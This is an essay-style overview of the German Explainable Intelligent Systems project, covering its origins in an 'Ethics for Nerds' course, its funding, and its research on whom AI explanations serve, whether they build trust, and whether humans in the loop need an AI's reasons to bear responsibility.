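# The Explainable Intelligent Systems project and DFKI's CERTAIN centre in Saarland, 2019–2025

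## What was the Explainable Intelligent Systems project?

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) was a German research project in which philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers asked why AI systems should be explainable and what explanations achieve. Its members worked at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, TU Dortmund and, later, the University of Bayreuth. The Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder independent of the carmaker, paid for the work in two stages between 2019 and 2024.

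The project addressed the difficulty of understanding why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Many of these systems learn their behaviour from examples, and the learning produces a huge collection of numbers. A person can learn almost nothing from those numbers about why a system ranked one job applicant above another, and the engineers who built it often can't explain the ranking any better than its users can. Researchers call such systems opaque, or black boxes. Systems can also be opaque for simpler reasons, such as a firm keeping its code secret, and *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the best way to make a system transparent depends on why it is opaque. The problem has persisted since the project ended. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a blog essay on large language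 models, says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that they probably couldn't always do so afterwards.

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how an AI system works or why it gave a particular output. Around 2020, people expected explanations to let users trust a system, let outsiders check it for unfairness, and keep somebody responsible for what it did. *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) observed that national and international guidelines already treated explainability as central to trustworthy AI. The Explainable Intelligent Systems team wrote on its website that "it is often claimed" that such explanations are needed, and much of the project's work examined that claim.

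Most of the cases that interested the team involve decision support systems, software that recommends a decision but leaves it to a person. For example, a program scores applicants and a personnel manager picks one, or a program proposes a treatment and a doctor prescribes it. The person who receives the recommendation and makes the final decision is called the "human in the loop". In the summary of their first grant, the researchers wrote that such software was already used in traffic control, health care, personnel management, policing and the courts, to lighten the load on decision-makers and inform them better. They also wanted humans to keep a part in all these decisions. It is hard to say, though, whether a person "in the loop" who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation is still deciding anything in a meaningful sense.

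### From a lecture to a research project

EIS grew out of teaching. Holger Hermanns, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, told Prußky in *Ethics for Nerds*, an article for the Volkswagen Foundation, that he had been helping to prepare a large research proposal when it emerged, very late, that one of the main applications would be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". Nobody could tell him whether this meant clearing up space debris or shooting down satellites. Alarmed, he asked his colleagues what they thought, and the conversation led to a course.

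The course, also called "Ethics for Nerds", has run every year since 2016. Hermanns developed it with Kevin Baum, who has degrees in both computer science and philosophy, and Sarah Sterz, who took the course and moved from computer science to philosophy. It was an elective, and professors such as Hermanns paid for it from their own chairs' funds. According to *Ethics for Nerds* (Baum and Sterz 2022), the course starts with moral theories, then covers formal argumentation and current topics such as surveillance, machine learning and the explainability of machines, and ends with a short part on robot ethics and superintelligence. Students write a term paper in which they defend a moral position against objections. In 2019 the course shared first place in a national text-message vote for the best university teaching project, which brought 2,000 euros.

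One reason Baum and Sterz give for teaching ethics to programmers is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they were able to assess the consequences of their actions and could at least suspect that the outcome might follow. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition on responsibility. A developer who never learned to recognise a moral problem may therefore bear less responsibility for causing one, and education helps to close this gap in responsibility. Members of the project later applied the same condition to users of AI in a 2022 paper on responsibility.

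While teaching the course, the lecturers also came across a question they could not answer. They had noticed that understandability seemed to matter for many of the things people demand of AI. In *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, a Saarland University press release from December 2020, Baum asked how far this connection holds and why, whether the methods coming out of XAI research can "even fulfill this role", and what follows if they cannot.

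This is a more sceptical starting point than the rest of the press release suggests. In the release, Lena Kästner, the project's leader, said that people can trust AI systems only if they understand why the systems decide as they do, and Hermanns said much the same. The team therefore presented as a premise what Baum had listed as an open question. Some of the team's most useful later work came from psychologists who tested that premise.

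### People and money

Kästner is a philosopher of mind and of science with a background in cognitive science and neuroscience. The other philosophers among the principal investigators were Ulla Wessels, an ethicist at Saarland University, and Eva Schmidt at TU Dortmund, who works on knowledge and on reasons for action. Hermanns led the computer science. Markus Langer, an industrial and organisational psychologist, studied how people react to automated decisions, for instance in job interviews. Georg Borges, who directs Saarland's Institute of Legal Informatics, was the lawyer among them. In an interview (Borges and Steffen, 2025), he says his personal mission is to create a new legal framework for AI.

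The project's *Our Team* page lists three of the younger members, Baum, Sterz and Timo Speith, under both philosophy and computer science. Speith and Baum were writing doctoral theses on how machine explainability bears on machine ethics, and Speith is an author of a large share of the project's papers.

The Volkswagen Foundation first funded the project with a planning grant of 149,900 euros for April to December 2019, according to the entry *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* in its project database. A second entry lists a full grant of 1,859,990 euros for May 2021 to May 2024, which leaves sixteen months between the grants without project money from the foundation. The 2020 press release instead dates the planning grant from February 2019 and puts the full grant at around 1.5 million euros. The full grant came from a programme on AI and the society of tomorrow, which gave about 12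 million euros to eight research alliances, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*.

In the summer and early autumn of 2019, during the project's planning year, the group took a joint panel to conferences in Rome, Bochum and Athens, with members speaking on different parts of the subject. Baum, Hermanns and Speith spoke on why explainable AI matters morally. Schmidt and Wessels, with Felix Bräuer, argued that reasonable trust in an artificial expert requires explanations that show its output to be rational. Kästner, Sesing and Daniel Oster asked what kind of explanation such an expert should provide, and Langer and two fellow psychologists asked how the kind of explanation changes people's reactions. The project's best-known papers, one from 2021 on the people explanations are meant to serve and the 2022 paper on responsibility, are on closely related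 topics.

In September of that year, Maximilian Köhl and Speith presented a paper in South Korea that treats explainability as a "non-functional requirement", a software engineering term for a quality that a system must have, such as speed or security, rather than a task it must perform. Baum took the subject to a wide range of audiences, which in June 2019 included a conference on pain medicine, a hospice (where he discussed computers that predict life expectancy) and Germany's freedom of information commissioners. His talk to the commissioners, *Weshalb wir KI verstehen können müssen* (Baum 2019), set out why people must be able to understand AI and what makes that difficult.

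The group also started a conference series, "Issues in Explainable AI". The first meeting took place in Saarbrücken from 30 September to 2 October 2019 and ended with a public discussion in a city hall. Saarland University named partners in Cambridge, Delft and Stanford for later events, but a month later TU Dortmund University named Cambridge, Delft and Hannover. EIS also cooperated with a larger research centre, Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems (CPEC), which Saarland University runs with TU Dresden. Hermanns is its spokesman. "Perspicuous" here means roughly that people can understand what the software does. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research, pays for CPEC. Some papers acknowledge both the EIS and CPEC grants, so it is not always clear which project produced a result.

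In March 2022 the Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) team announced that Kästner had accepted a chair at the University of Bayreuth. She remained project leader, and Bayreuth became the third site. Publications continued after the funding ended. The EIS publications listed in the University of Bayreuth's *Projekte* (2026) include a 2026 article on what AI ethics is and what it is good for.

### Can software supply evidence against a person?

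Borges and Andreas Sesing (later Sesing-Wagenpfeil) carried out the legal side of the project, which one paper illustrates well. In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) asked whether probabilities from a computer program can ever be enough to convict someone or to justify a harsher sentence. Courts are rightly wary of bare statistics. If 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, each of them is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet it would be unjust to pick one at random and convict her. Schmidt and colleagues take their test from the philosopher Martin Smith: evidence counts against an individual if her innocence, given that evidence, would call for a special explanation. If a camera filmed a prisoner in the attack, she can be innocent only if, say, someone tampered with the video. The prisoner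 picked at random may just be the one who stood aside. COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a convict is to reoffend, fails this test. A judge relied partly on its score in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, but the score reflects how people with similar features behave, and it takes no special explanation for one man in such a group not to reoffend. DNA software can pass. Martell Chubbs was convicted in 2016 of a murder committed in 1977, with only a DNA match to connect him to it, and the program TrueAllele rated the match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental one. Starting from 800,000 possible culprits, Schmidt and colleagues calculate odds of about two trillion to one that the DNA was his. He could then be innocent only through an enormous coincidence, so his guilt is the best explanation of the match, and they argue that evidence of this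 kind meets Smith's test. However, the result depends heavily on TrueAllele's figure. An earlier laboratory had put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000, and with that figure the same calculation gives odds of about eighty to one that the DNA came from someone else. Schmidt and colleagues mention the discrepancy, assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele was right, and leave for another occasion the fact that such programs are often trade secrets. They concede that a judge who cannot examine the program can only accept or reject its evidence.

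### The promised framework

Judges, doctors and personnel managers need different things from an explanation, and one that helps an engineer may confuse a patient. Because circumstances affect both whether an explanation is adequate and whether it produces understanding, the Explainable Intelligent Systems researchers expected the answers to their questions to vary from case to case. They therefore promised a "context-sensitive framework for explainability", which would "in the near future" help scientists, politicians and other interested parties to guide research and policy on intelligent systems.

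That promise is demanding because a framework has to specify which aspects of the context determine the right explanation, and how. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic program, or an official writing rules for one, should be able to look up which kind of explanation to ask for, whom it is for, and what good it can be expected to do. Working out what good an explanation does requires evidence about real people as well as conceptual work, which is presumably why the project included psychologists from the start.

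Hermanns became more cautious in describing the aim. In 2020 he said that AI decisions must be understandable for people to trust them. In a later interview (Hermanns and Steffen, 2025), he still calls for explanations that fit the context and situation. However, he thinks the resulting requirements may not be suited to promoting trust but might promote trustworthiness, which he regards as an indicator of when trust is justified.

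## Whom are explanations of AI for, and do they deliver?

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people who demand explainable software often leave it unclear what they are demanding. To make the demand something engineers can work with, they asked how a developer can find out which explanations people need from a system, write those needs down, and later verify that the finished system meets them. They sketched how this might work for an imaginary hiring program. In the long term, they hoped for a standard procedure for certifying software as explainable.

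*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines an explanation by its effect on a particular group of people. A text, picture or sound explains some aspect of a system to a group if, and only if, any representative member of the group who takes it in comes to understand that aspect. The paper's example is a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. The log of traffic messages contains this reason and may explain the detour to an engineer, but an average driver could not understand it. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough for the driver.

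Explainability also depends on time, since a complicated matter may not be explainable to someone in a hurry even if it would be to the same person with a free afternoon. Bohlender and Köhl therefore suggest adding a context to the definition. Later work routinely includes one. The top requirement in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) is that a system be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a particular thing that needs explaining.

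Once these blanks are filled in, an engineer can specify and test explainability. A developer can work from a requirement such as "An average driver must be able to understand, at the wheel, why the route leaves the motorway", whereas "The system must be explainable" is too vague. A tester can check the specific requirement by showing the symbol to some average drivers and finding out what they understood. Under the definition, the drivers must actually understand, not just feel that they do. Success at a task does not prove understanding either, since an engineer can install a finished bug fix without understanding the bug.

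Bohlender and Köhl admit that this moves the difficulty from "explanation" to "understanding", and they leave the question of what understanding means for each group to further research. Explainability requirements are still hard to specify in practice. According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a requirement has to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and by what criteria someone will accept it. Explainability may also conflict with security or cost. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) reports that Köhl and colleagues proposed mapping explainability in one diagram with a system's other quality requirements to limit such conflicts.

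### Five groups of people

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), the project's main paper on whom explanations are for, distinguishes five classes of stakeholder. Users, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, act on a system's recommendations. They want the system to be usable and want to know how far to trust it, because users who trust it too little keep interfering and those who trust it too much stop questioning its output. Developers want to check that the system works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties, such as patients, defendants and job applicants, want it to be fair and ethical. Deployers, such as hospital managers, decide to bring a system into use, and they want it to be legal and people to accept it. Regulators, who here include ethicists and lawyers as well as politicians, want trustworthy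 systems and somebody to hold accountable for mistakes. One person can belong to several classes.

Langer and colleagues call anything a stakeholder wants from a system a desideratum. They found more than 100 publications claiming that explanations help satisfy desiderata, and listed 29 of these, including responsibility. Most of the publications asserted the benefit without testing it. Where a publication did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class of stakeholders mostly by common sense. The list is therefore a good record of what researchers hoped for around 2020, but weaker evidence of what patients or judges want.

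Not every desideratum deserves to be satisfied. Someone with a low score on a recruitment test may want to know why, but the answer could help people game the test.

### Being fair and being able to tell

A system can be fair without anyone being able to know it. Langer and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Fairness is "substantially" satisfied if the system is fair, and "epistemically" satisfied for a stakeholder if she can assess whether, and to what extent, it is fair. Explanations can contribute to the epistemic satisfaction of any desideratum, but their contribution to substantial satisfaction varies considerably.

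Understanding an AI system can help people judge whether a goal such as autonomy or trust is met, and it can also help achieve that goal, but it doesn't always do both. For a user who wants to keep her autonomy, it does both, because understanding a recommendation lets her judge how freely she is deciding and also makes her decision freer. A regulator who learns how a system works can judge whether it meets ethical standards, but the system becomes more ethical only if someone repairs it. If the goal is trust, a user who learns about a system's weaknesses can better judge how much to trust it, but may trust it less as a result.

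### From a method to a satisfied desideratum

Langer and colleagues describe a chain in which an explanation method provides information about a system, the information helps a stakeholder understand it, and her understanding affects how far the system satisfies her desideratum. If the desideratum remains unsatisfied, that may be a reason to adjust or replace the method.

Some systems, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough for an expert to read directly. For the rest, developers apply a separate "post-hoc" method after training. These methods may be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the system's overall behaviour. Local information can mislead people about the system as a whole, while global information tends to be complex and require more background knowledge.

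In the model, context affects the two later links. Time pressure, stress or a heavy workload can make a person understand less from the same information. She needs to understand more when the stakes are high, as with a sentencing program. Whether she likes the outcome also matters. Langer and colleagues cite Kizilcec's finding that explanatory information changed people's views of a decision's fairness only when the outcome violated their expectations.

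In a hypothetical case, a bank's program recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed woman, and the clerk follows the recommendation.

The applicant wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly. A local method could list the features of her file that counted most, or show what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. The explanation fails at the first step if the list gives her irregular income as the reason when the program relied on her postcode. It fails at the second step if the bank gives her a chart of numerical weights that she can't read. If the information is accurate and she understands that her postcode counted against her, she can tell that the decision was unfair, which may give her grounds for a complaint, but the explanation doesn't make the decision any fairer.

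The clerk, by contrast, needs to know when the program's recommendations are unreliable, for example because it was trained on data from very few self-employed customers. A list of what counted against this applicant won't show him that. If he has ten minutes per customer, he may not read a thorough report on the program's limits.

The regulator has little interest in a single refusal, because each refusal can look reasonable on its own while the program disadvantages a whole group. She needs global information, and she may get it from one of the bank's developers rather than from the program. Langer and colleagues allow for such human go-betweens but note that they must understand the system first. A developer employed by the bank may also have a conflict of interest. If the regulator finds discrimination, the bank has to change the program, because further explanation won't remove it. The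 bank may fear that applicants who understand the scoring will learn to manipulate it.

The model is useful mainly for diagnosis. When a desideratum remains unsatisfied, Langer and colleagues recommend checking whether the stakeholder has understood enough to assess the system. If not, the information or the method needs improving; otherwise, further explanation probably won't help. The model falls well short of the framework the project promised, in which a hospital could look up the right kind of explanation. Langer and colleagues write that matching desiderata and stakeholders to methods "goes far beyond what a single paper can achieve", and that nobody can foresee all the effects of context without knowing the concrete situation.

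### Do explanations make people trust a system?

Kästner and Hermanns both said in 2020 that people can trust AI only if they understand its decisions. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), another paper the project funded, concluded that the evidence doesn't support a general link between explanations and trust. Some experiments found that explanations raise trust, but others found that they have no effect or lower it. Kizilcec, for instance, found that too much information eroded trust.

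Some of the awkward results came from members of the project. Langer and colleagues report that participants who received additional information about an automated personnel selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less. In another experiment, by Langer, Baum, Schlicker and others, explanations made no difference to how just automated scheduling decisions seemed to healthcare workers. Acceptance and perceived justice are not the same as trust, though researchers usually associate perceived justice with it.

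Kästner and colleagues don't find such results surprising. A person who already trusts a system completely can't trust it more, and an explanation that nobody can follow may change nothing. An explanation may also lower trust by exposing a fault, in which case it has worked as intended.

They advise engineers to aim for trustworthiness instead of trust. Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is mainly a property of the system. A judge may trust a risk-assessment program that is racist and therefore untrustworthy, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that he knows to be reliable. They define a system as trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if and only if it works properly there and she would be justified if she came to believe that it does. "Works properly" is deliberately vague. A hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if nobody wrote fairness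 into its specification.

Designers have more influence over trustworthiness than over trust, which also depends on advertising, past experience and the attitudes of a person's friends. A trustworthy program in a courtroom is also likely to do less harm than an untrustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. Explanations help with the second half of the definition, since someone who understands a system has better grounds for believing it works.

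Kästner and colleagues stress that this last point is theoretical and that psychological experiments can't settle it. The point is plausible, but it makes explanations only one source of such grounds. In their example, a new cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. A good clinical trial might give the oncologist sufficient grounds without explaining how the system works.

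### What an evaluation can show

Whether an explanation seems to work depends partly on which stage of the explanatory process a researcher examines. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023), also funded by the project, sorts evaluation methods by the stage they test.

Researchers can test the information in an explanation by checking its fidelity, meaning whether it reflects how the system reached its output, or by asking people to rate how satisfying they find it on a five-point scale. Neither result shows that anyone has understood the system. To test understanding, some researchers measure the size of a model, assuming that people understand small models better, but some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Others ask people whether they have understood, but people sometimes sincerely say yes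 and then get follow-up questions wrong.

Researchers can measure the desideratum directly, such as trust or how well person and machine perform together, but this can't show why an explanation succeeded or failed. Speith and Langer point out that an explanation may raise trust merely by making the output look justified. A researcher who measured only trust would then record a success, even though the explanation hadn't improved anyone's understanding. The personnel selection experiment raises a similar difficulty, because lower acceptance alone doesn't show whether participants misunderstood the system or understood it and disliked what they learned.

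Speith and Langer therefore want researchers to test all three stages. In the literature they sorted, which they don't present as representative, they found no way to measure a desideratum without human participants, and they noted that the field had no gold standard for evaluation. Three years later, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) again reviewed the evaluation of explainable AI and proposed a framework for evaluating it.

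### Do explanations cost performance?

An engineer might still object that the best-performing systems are the hardest to explain. Cynthia Rudin, an influential critic of post-hoc explanation, denies that developers usually face such a trade-off. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) sets out her argument and replies to it.

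Rudin's criticism concerns the first link of the chain. She argues that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful to the system, leave things out and are unhelpful in most contexts. Such an explanation may rely on quite different features from the system's, and so hide, for example, that a patient was denied treatment because of racial bias. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to build models that people can understand directly. She thinks this usually wouldn't reduce accuracy, because at least one of the models that perform almost equally well at a task is typically simple.

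Crook and colleagues reply that researchers can test fidelity. Adebayo and others devised a check for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to an output, and only some methods passed. Even an incomplete explanation can expose a system that relies on irrelevant features. Crook and colleagues also argue that some domains probably contain patterns too complex for any simple model to learn. They infer this from image recognition and language processing, where large networks that learn their own features overtook systems whose features researchers had spent decades designing by hand. They think developers should judge the trade-off case by case, based on the domain, the available resources and the risks.

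This is convincing for images and language, where the raw input consists of pixels or fragments of text. It is much less convincing for the loan, because a loan file contains things like income and debts, which already mean something to a person. Rudin's advice looks right there unless someone shows that a complex model predicts a good deal better. The assumption that readable models predict worse is still disputed. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated readable models in light of a new generation of such methods.

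### If people do understand

A more radical objection applies even if explanations do produce understanding, because it concerns the last link in the chain. Sometimes people can check an output independently, as when a biopsy shows whether a program was right about a tumour. Doctors may then learn something from an explanation, but they are entitled to rely on the program because of its record. Nobody can verify, for example, that a program picked the best applicant, and explaining how it chose doesn't make the choice right. So if it was wrong to leave the choice to an opaque system, explanations won't solve the problem.

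The objection is strong against the idea that an explanation can justify a decision, but weaker against using explanations to find faults. There may be no way to verify who most deserved a loan, but an applicant can still see that her postcode was a bad reason to refuse her. That knowledge has ethical value if she or a regulator can act on it.

Later work from the group sets a higher standard for understanding and is more cautious about its benefits. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that much of explainable AI uses a divide-and-conquer strategy that fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. Mechanistic interpretability, which breaks a system down into parts by their function, can produce detailed explanations. But in *Understanding and the Black Box Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that the project helped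 to fund, Crook (2025) warns that it takes significant time and labour. Crook treats understanding as a set of abilities, which suits engineers because testers can observe what people are able to do. Crook also argues that data-driven systems in psychiatry are unlikely to transform results for patients, even if researchers overcome the systems' opacity.

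## Must a person know an AI's reasons to be responsible for the decision?

An explanation might matter even if it doesn't improve a decision, because the person who makes the decision may need it in order to be responsible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend this view. By responsibility they mean that it is fitting to blame or praise someone. A responsibility gap, a term they take from Andreas Matthias, arises when an AI-based decision does harm and nobody can properly take the blame. Their argument has six steps:

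1. When an AI-based decision does serious harm, there should be someone who deserves the blame.
2. If the system decides alone, there often isn't, because too many people had a hand in it or nobody could have foreseen the harm.
3. Such decisions therefore often need a human in the loop.
4. She is responsible only if she meets the epistemic condition, which means that she must be in a position to know what she is doing.
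5. If she disagrees with the system and her own reasons aren't conclusive, she can't meet that condition without an explanation of its recommendation.
6. The most suitable explanation states the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues write "often" because they think this is one good way to secure responsibility, and perhaps the only one in some settings.

### Why should anyone be to blame?

In the paper's main case, Herbert is a human resources manager and April, a Black woman, applies for a management job at his company. If Herbert rejects her because of her race and gender, he deserves blame. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, April suffers the same wrong, but no person has excluded her.

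Baum and colleagues first appeal to incentives. If Herbert can expect blame or legal penalties for discriminating, he will probably decide more carefully. Someone might object that whoever built or bought the system has the same incentive. Baum and colleagues reply that nobody has this incentive if nobody could foresee the discrimination, and that if only the developer risks blame or penalties, the firms using the system can be careless without facing consequences.

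Baum and colleagues also appeal to justice. Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, has nobody to blame, and it would make no sense for her to demand an apology. April's case seems different, since people built and ran the system that harmed her. But perhaps April only needs someone who can give the reasons for the decision and regret it. Philosophers call this answerability, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases its account of oversight on it. On this account, the responsible person first owes an answer, and risks blame only if the answer is inadequate. Baum and colleagues think April should also be able to resent someone, but they admit this is debatable.

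I don't think this dispute matters much, because a manager who can't see why a system rejected an applicant can't give her much of an answer.

 Baum and colleagues themselves note that knowing the system's reasons would make Herbert answerable as well as open to blame.

### Why not blame the company?

People can be responsible for a fully automated decision only indirectly, when an earlier fault of theirs, such as buying a bad system, led to the harm. When many people contribute, it is hard to find out who was at fault, and possibly nobody was. Companies can also exploit this confusion to excuse themselves.

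Even a careful developer may fail to foresee the harm. Traits such as sexual orientation are often missing from the data, which makes it hard to test for bias based on them. A well-tested system can also go wrong when features combine in an unusual way. Baum and colleagues imagine the least biased hiring system anyone could build, which still treats a small group unfairly. Its developers did the best they could, so they don't deserve blame, but the people in that group have still been wronged.

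One worry is that this lets companies escape responsibility. Baum and colleagues reply that companies can still be indirectly responsible if they could and should have done more, and that the law can make them pay for damage even when they aren't morally at fault. Some of the worry remains, because a human in the loop is a convenient scapegoat. They observe that when a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, the most obvious candidate for blame was the operator who was supposed to intervene. Step 4 gives such people some protection, since a company that tells Herbert nothing about how its system works can't fairly blame him for the system's bias.

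Baum and colleagues also accept that full automation is sometimes better. If self-driving cars were clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to hand over control with an explanation, it might be right to tolerate a responsibility gap. A gap may also be tolerable for film recommendations, where little is at stake, but not for lethal autonomous weapons. They believe such exceptions are few, which is partly an empirical bet. The bet gets riskier as systems outperform people at more tasks, because more people come to harm when a worse decision-maker stays in charge.

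### Why can't Herbert just decide?

Suppose the company puts Herbert in the loop. The epistemic condition requires him to know what he is doing under the relevant description. If someone flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour, she knows she is turning on the light but not that she is electrocuting anyone, so she isn't directly responsible for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system that a trustworthy body has accredited, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

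An explanation could change that by showing that April's university, hobbies and postcode counted heavily against her. Herbert may then notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates. He needs some background knowledge to become suspicious, so Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations make the condition easier to meet.

In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. Her relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, useful foreign language and work experience abroad are good but not conclusive reasons to pick her. The system leaves her out of its top three without an explanation. It may be biased against her, or it may have found that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the system's reasons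 against his own. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice is arbitrary either way, because he doesn't know whether following the system would wrong April or whether overruling it would harm the company.

Unexplained recommendations therefore create a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, the recommendation is pointless. If he disagrees with the system and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

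The first half of the dilemma seems too strong. Agreement from an independent, reliable source can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and a system that narrows a thousand applications to ten saves him weeks.

One objection to the second half is that if the system had usually been right when it and Herbert disagreed, following it wouldn't be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the two may have equally good track records, and that a record is often hard to establish. The reply works better for hiring than for medicine, where a biopsy may settle who was right. Mishra argues in an Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that doctors can deal with the ethical and epistemic problems of opaque systems without explanations. By contrast, in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), which the project helped to fund, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue that a doctor doesn't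 gain knowledge by relying on an opaque system, even a reliable one. They assume that knowledge requires "safety", roughly that the belief could not easily have been false.

A good record gives Herbert a sensible basis for choosing, but he can't learn from it that April is one of the rare cases in which a reliable system discriminates. He does know, however, that systems like this one can have hidden biases, so he might be to blame for knowingly taking a risk with April's application, even if he isn't to blame for discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out this lesser kind of responsibility.

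### What would the system have to tell him?

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on. Someone may eat spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. That is her motivating reason, but according to Baum and colleagues it isn't a normative one, because the belief is false. Systems make mistakes too, so Baum and colleagues want an explanation to give the system's motivating reasons, so that a person can check whether they are good reasons.

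Herbert can then find out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. In a disagreement of fact, they have different information, for instance about how much work experience April has, and Herbert can look it up. In a disagreement of relation, they use the same facts but may weigh them differently or differ on whether a fact cancels another reason.

For example, suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as a "disabler", meaning that her Yale degree no longer counts in her favour, and also as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, whom the paper describes as a person of low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks the bribe counts in April's favour because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company. If he learns how the system treated the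 bribe, he can overrule the recommendation or realise that honesty matters more, and he is responsible in either case.

A counterfactual explanation would instead tell Herbert that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed the university. This doesn't reveal whether the system disregarded her Yale degree because of the bribe, counted the bribe against her, or did both, and Herbert agrees with only one of those. A second counterfactual could help by comparing April with an otherwise identical applicant who never went to Yale. If the system only disregarded the degree, the two should rank equally, and if it also counted the bribe against her, April should rank lower. Counterfactuals can therefore convey the same information, but Herbert has to work it out, which is roughly Baum and colleagues' objection to them.

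Real systems may use thousands or millions of parameters. Baum and colleagues therefore want an explanation to start with the few most relevant reasons, including their strengths and roles, and to give more on request. They leave it to psychologists and others to find out which reasons are most relevant.

### Does a system have reasons at all?

Baum and colleagues see three obstacles: the system may not reason at all, people may have no access to its reasoning, or the reasoning may be too complicated for anyone to understand. In response, they define a system's reasons by their function. A piece of information is a reason if it plays the right role in producing the recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of anything. They add that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify far more complex processes.

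They suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases and reading the reasons from the simpler model. An existing method, LIME, explains individual outputs this way. If LIME shows that a system labelled a picture "wolf" because it contained snow, the user knows that something is wrong.

Graff replies to this proposal in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025). On one family of views, reason explanations describe the states that cause an action. Graff doubts that the internal states of a black-box model could amount to taking something as a reason. On another family of views, reason explanations show why a decision looked good to the person who made it, which presupposes concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. Graff thinks black-box models don't meet that requirement either. He recommends calling explanations of these models causal,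 because talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead people to rely on the systems too much.

In their talk *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the idea that it can be right to explain a system's outputs by its reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to make the idea precise with a formal theory of reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison between AI systems and people, arguing that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque.

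Even if Graff is right, Herbert could still get much of what he needs. If he learns that a postcode lowered April's score, and by how much, he can object to it whether or not the postcode was a "reason". A more practical difficulty is that Baum and colleagues require an explanation to name the information that actually contributed to the recommendation and to exclude confabulations (made-up reasons). Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods suggests that a simpler model may not meet this requirement.

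People may also start to blame a system that gives reasons, and so lose sight of the humans behind it, according to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). This wouldn't change who deserves the blame, but it could weaken Herbert's incentive to be careful.

### Control instead of knowledge

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control as a different way to close responsibility gaps. Under its "tracking" condition, the behaviour of the whole arrangement of people, rules and technology must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Under its "tracing" condition, at least one person involved must understand what the technology can do and be aware of her moral responsibility for it. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026)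 applies this account to medicine.

Baum and colleagues want Herbert to know the system's reasons, whereas the tracking condition requires people's reasons to shape what the system does. A hiring system could meet that condition without explaining its rankings. Baum and colleagues are less optimistic that anyone can be responsible for what a fully autonomous system does, and they start from what a person knows rather than what she controls. Still, they think that keeping a human in the loop and giving her reason explanations may be one way to achieve meaningful control.

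Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a human in the loop isn't enough, partly because control is spread among developers, doctors, patients and managers, who have unequal power. This shows a limit of the Herbert case. If Herbert's boss punishes him every time he overrules the system, knowing its reasons won't give him much of a choice.

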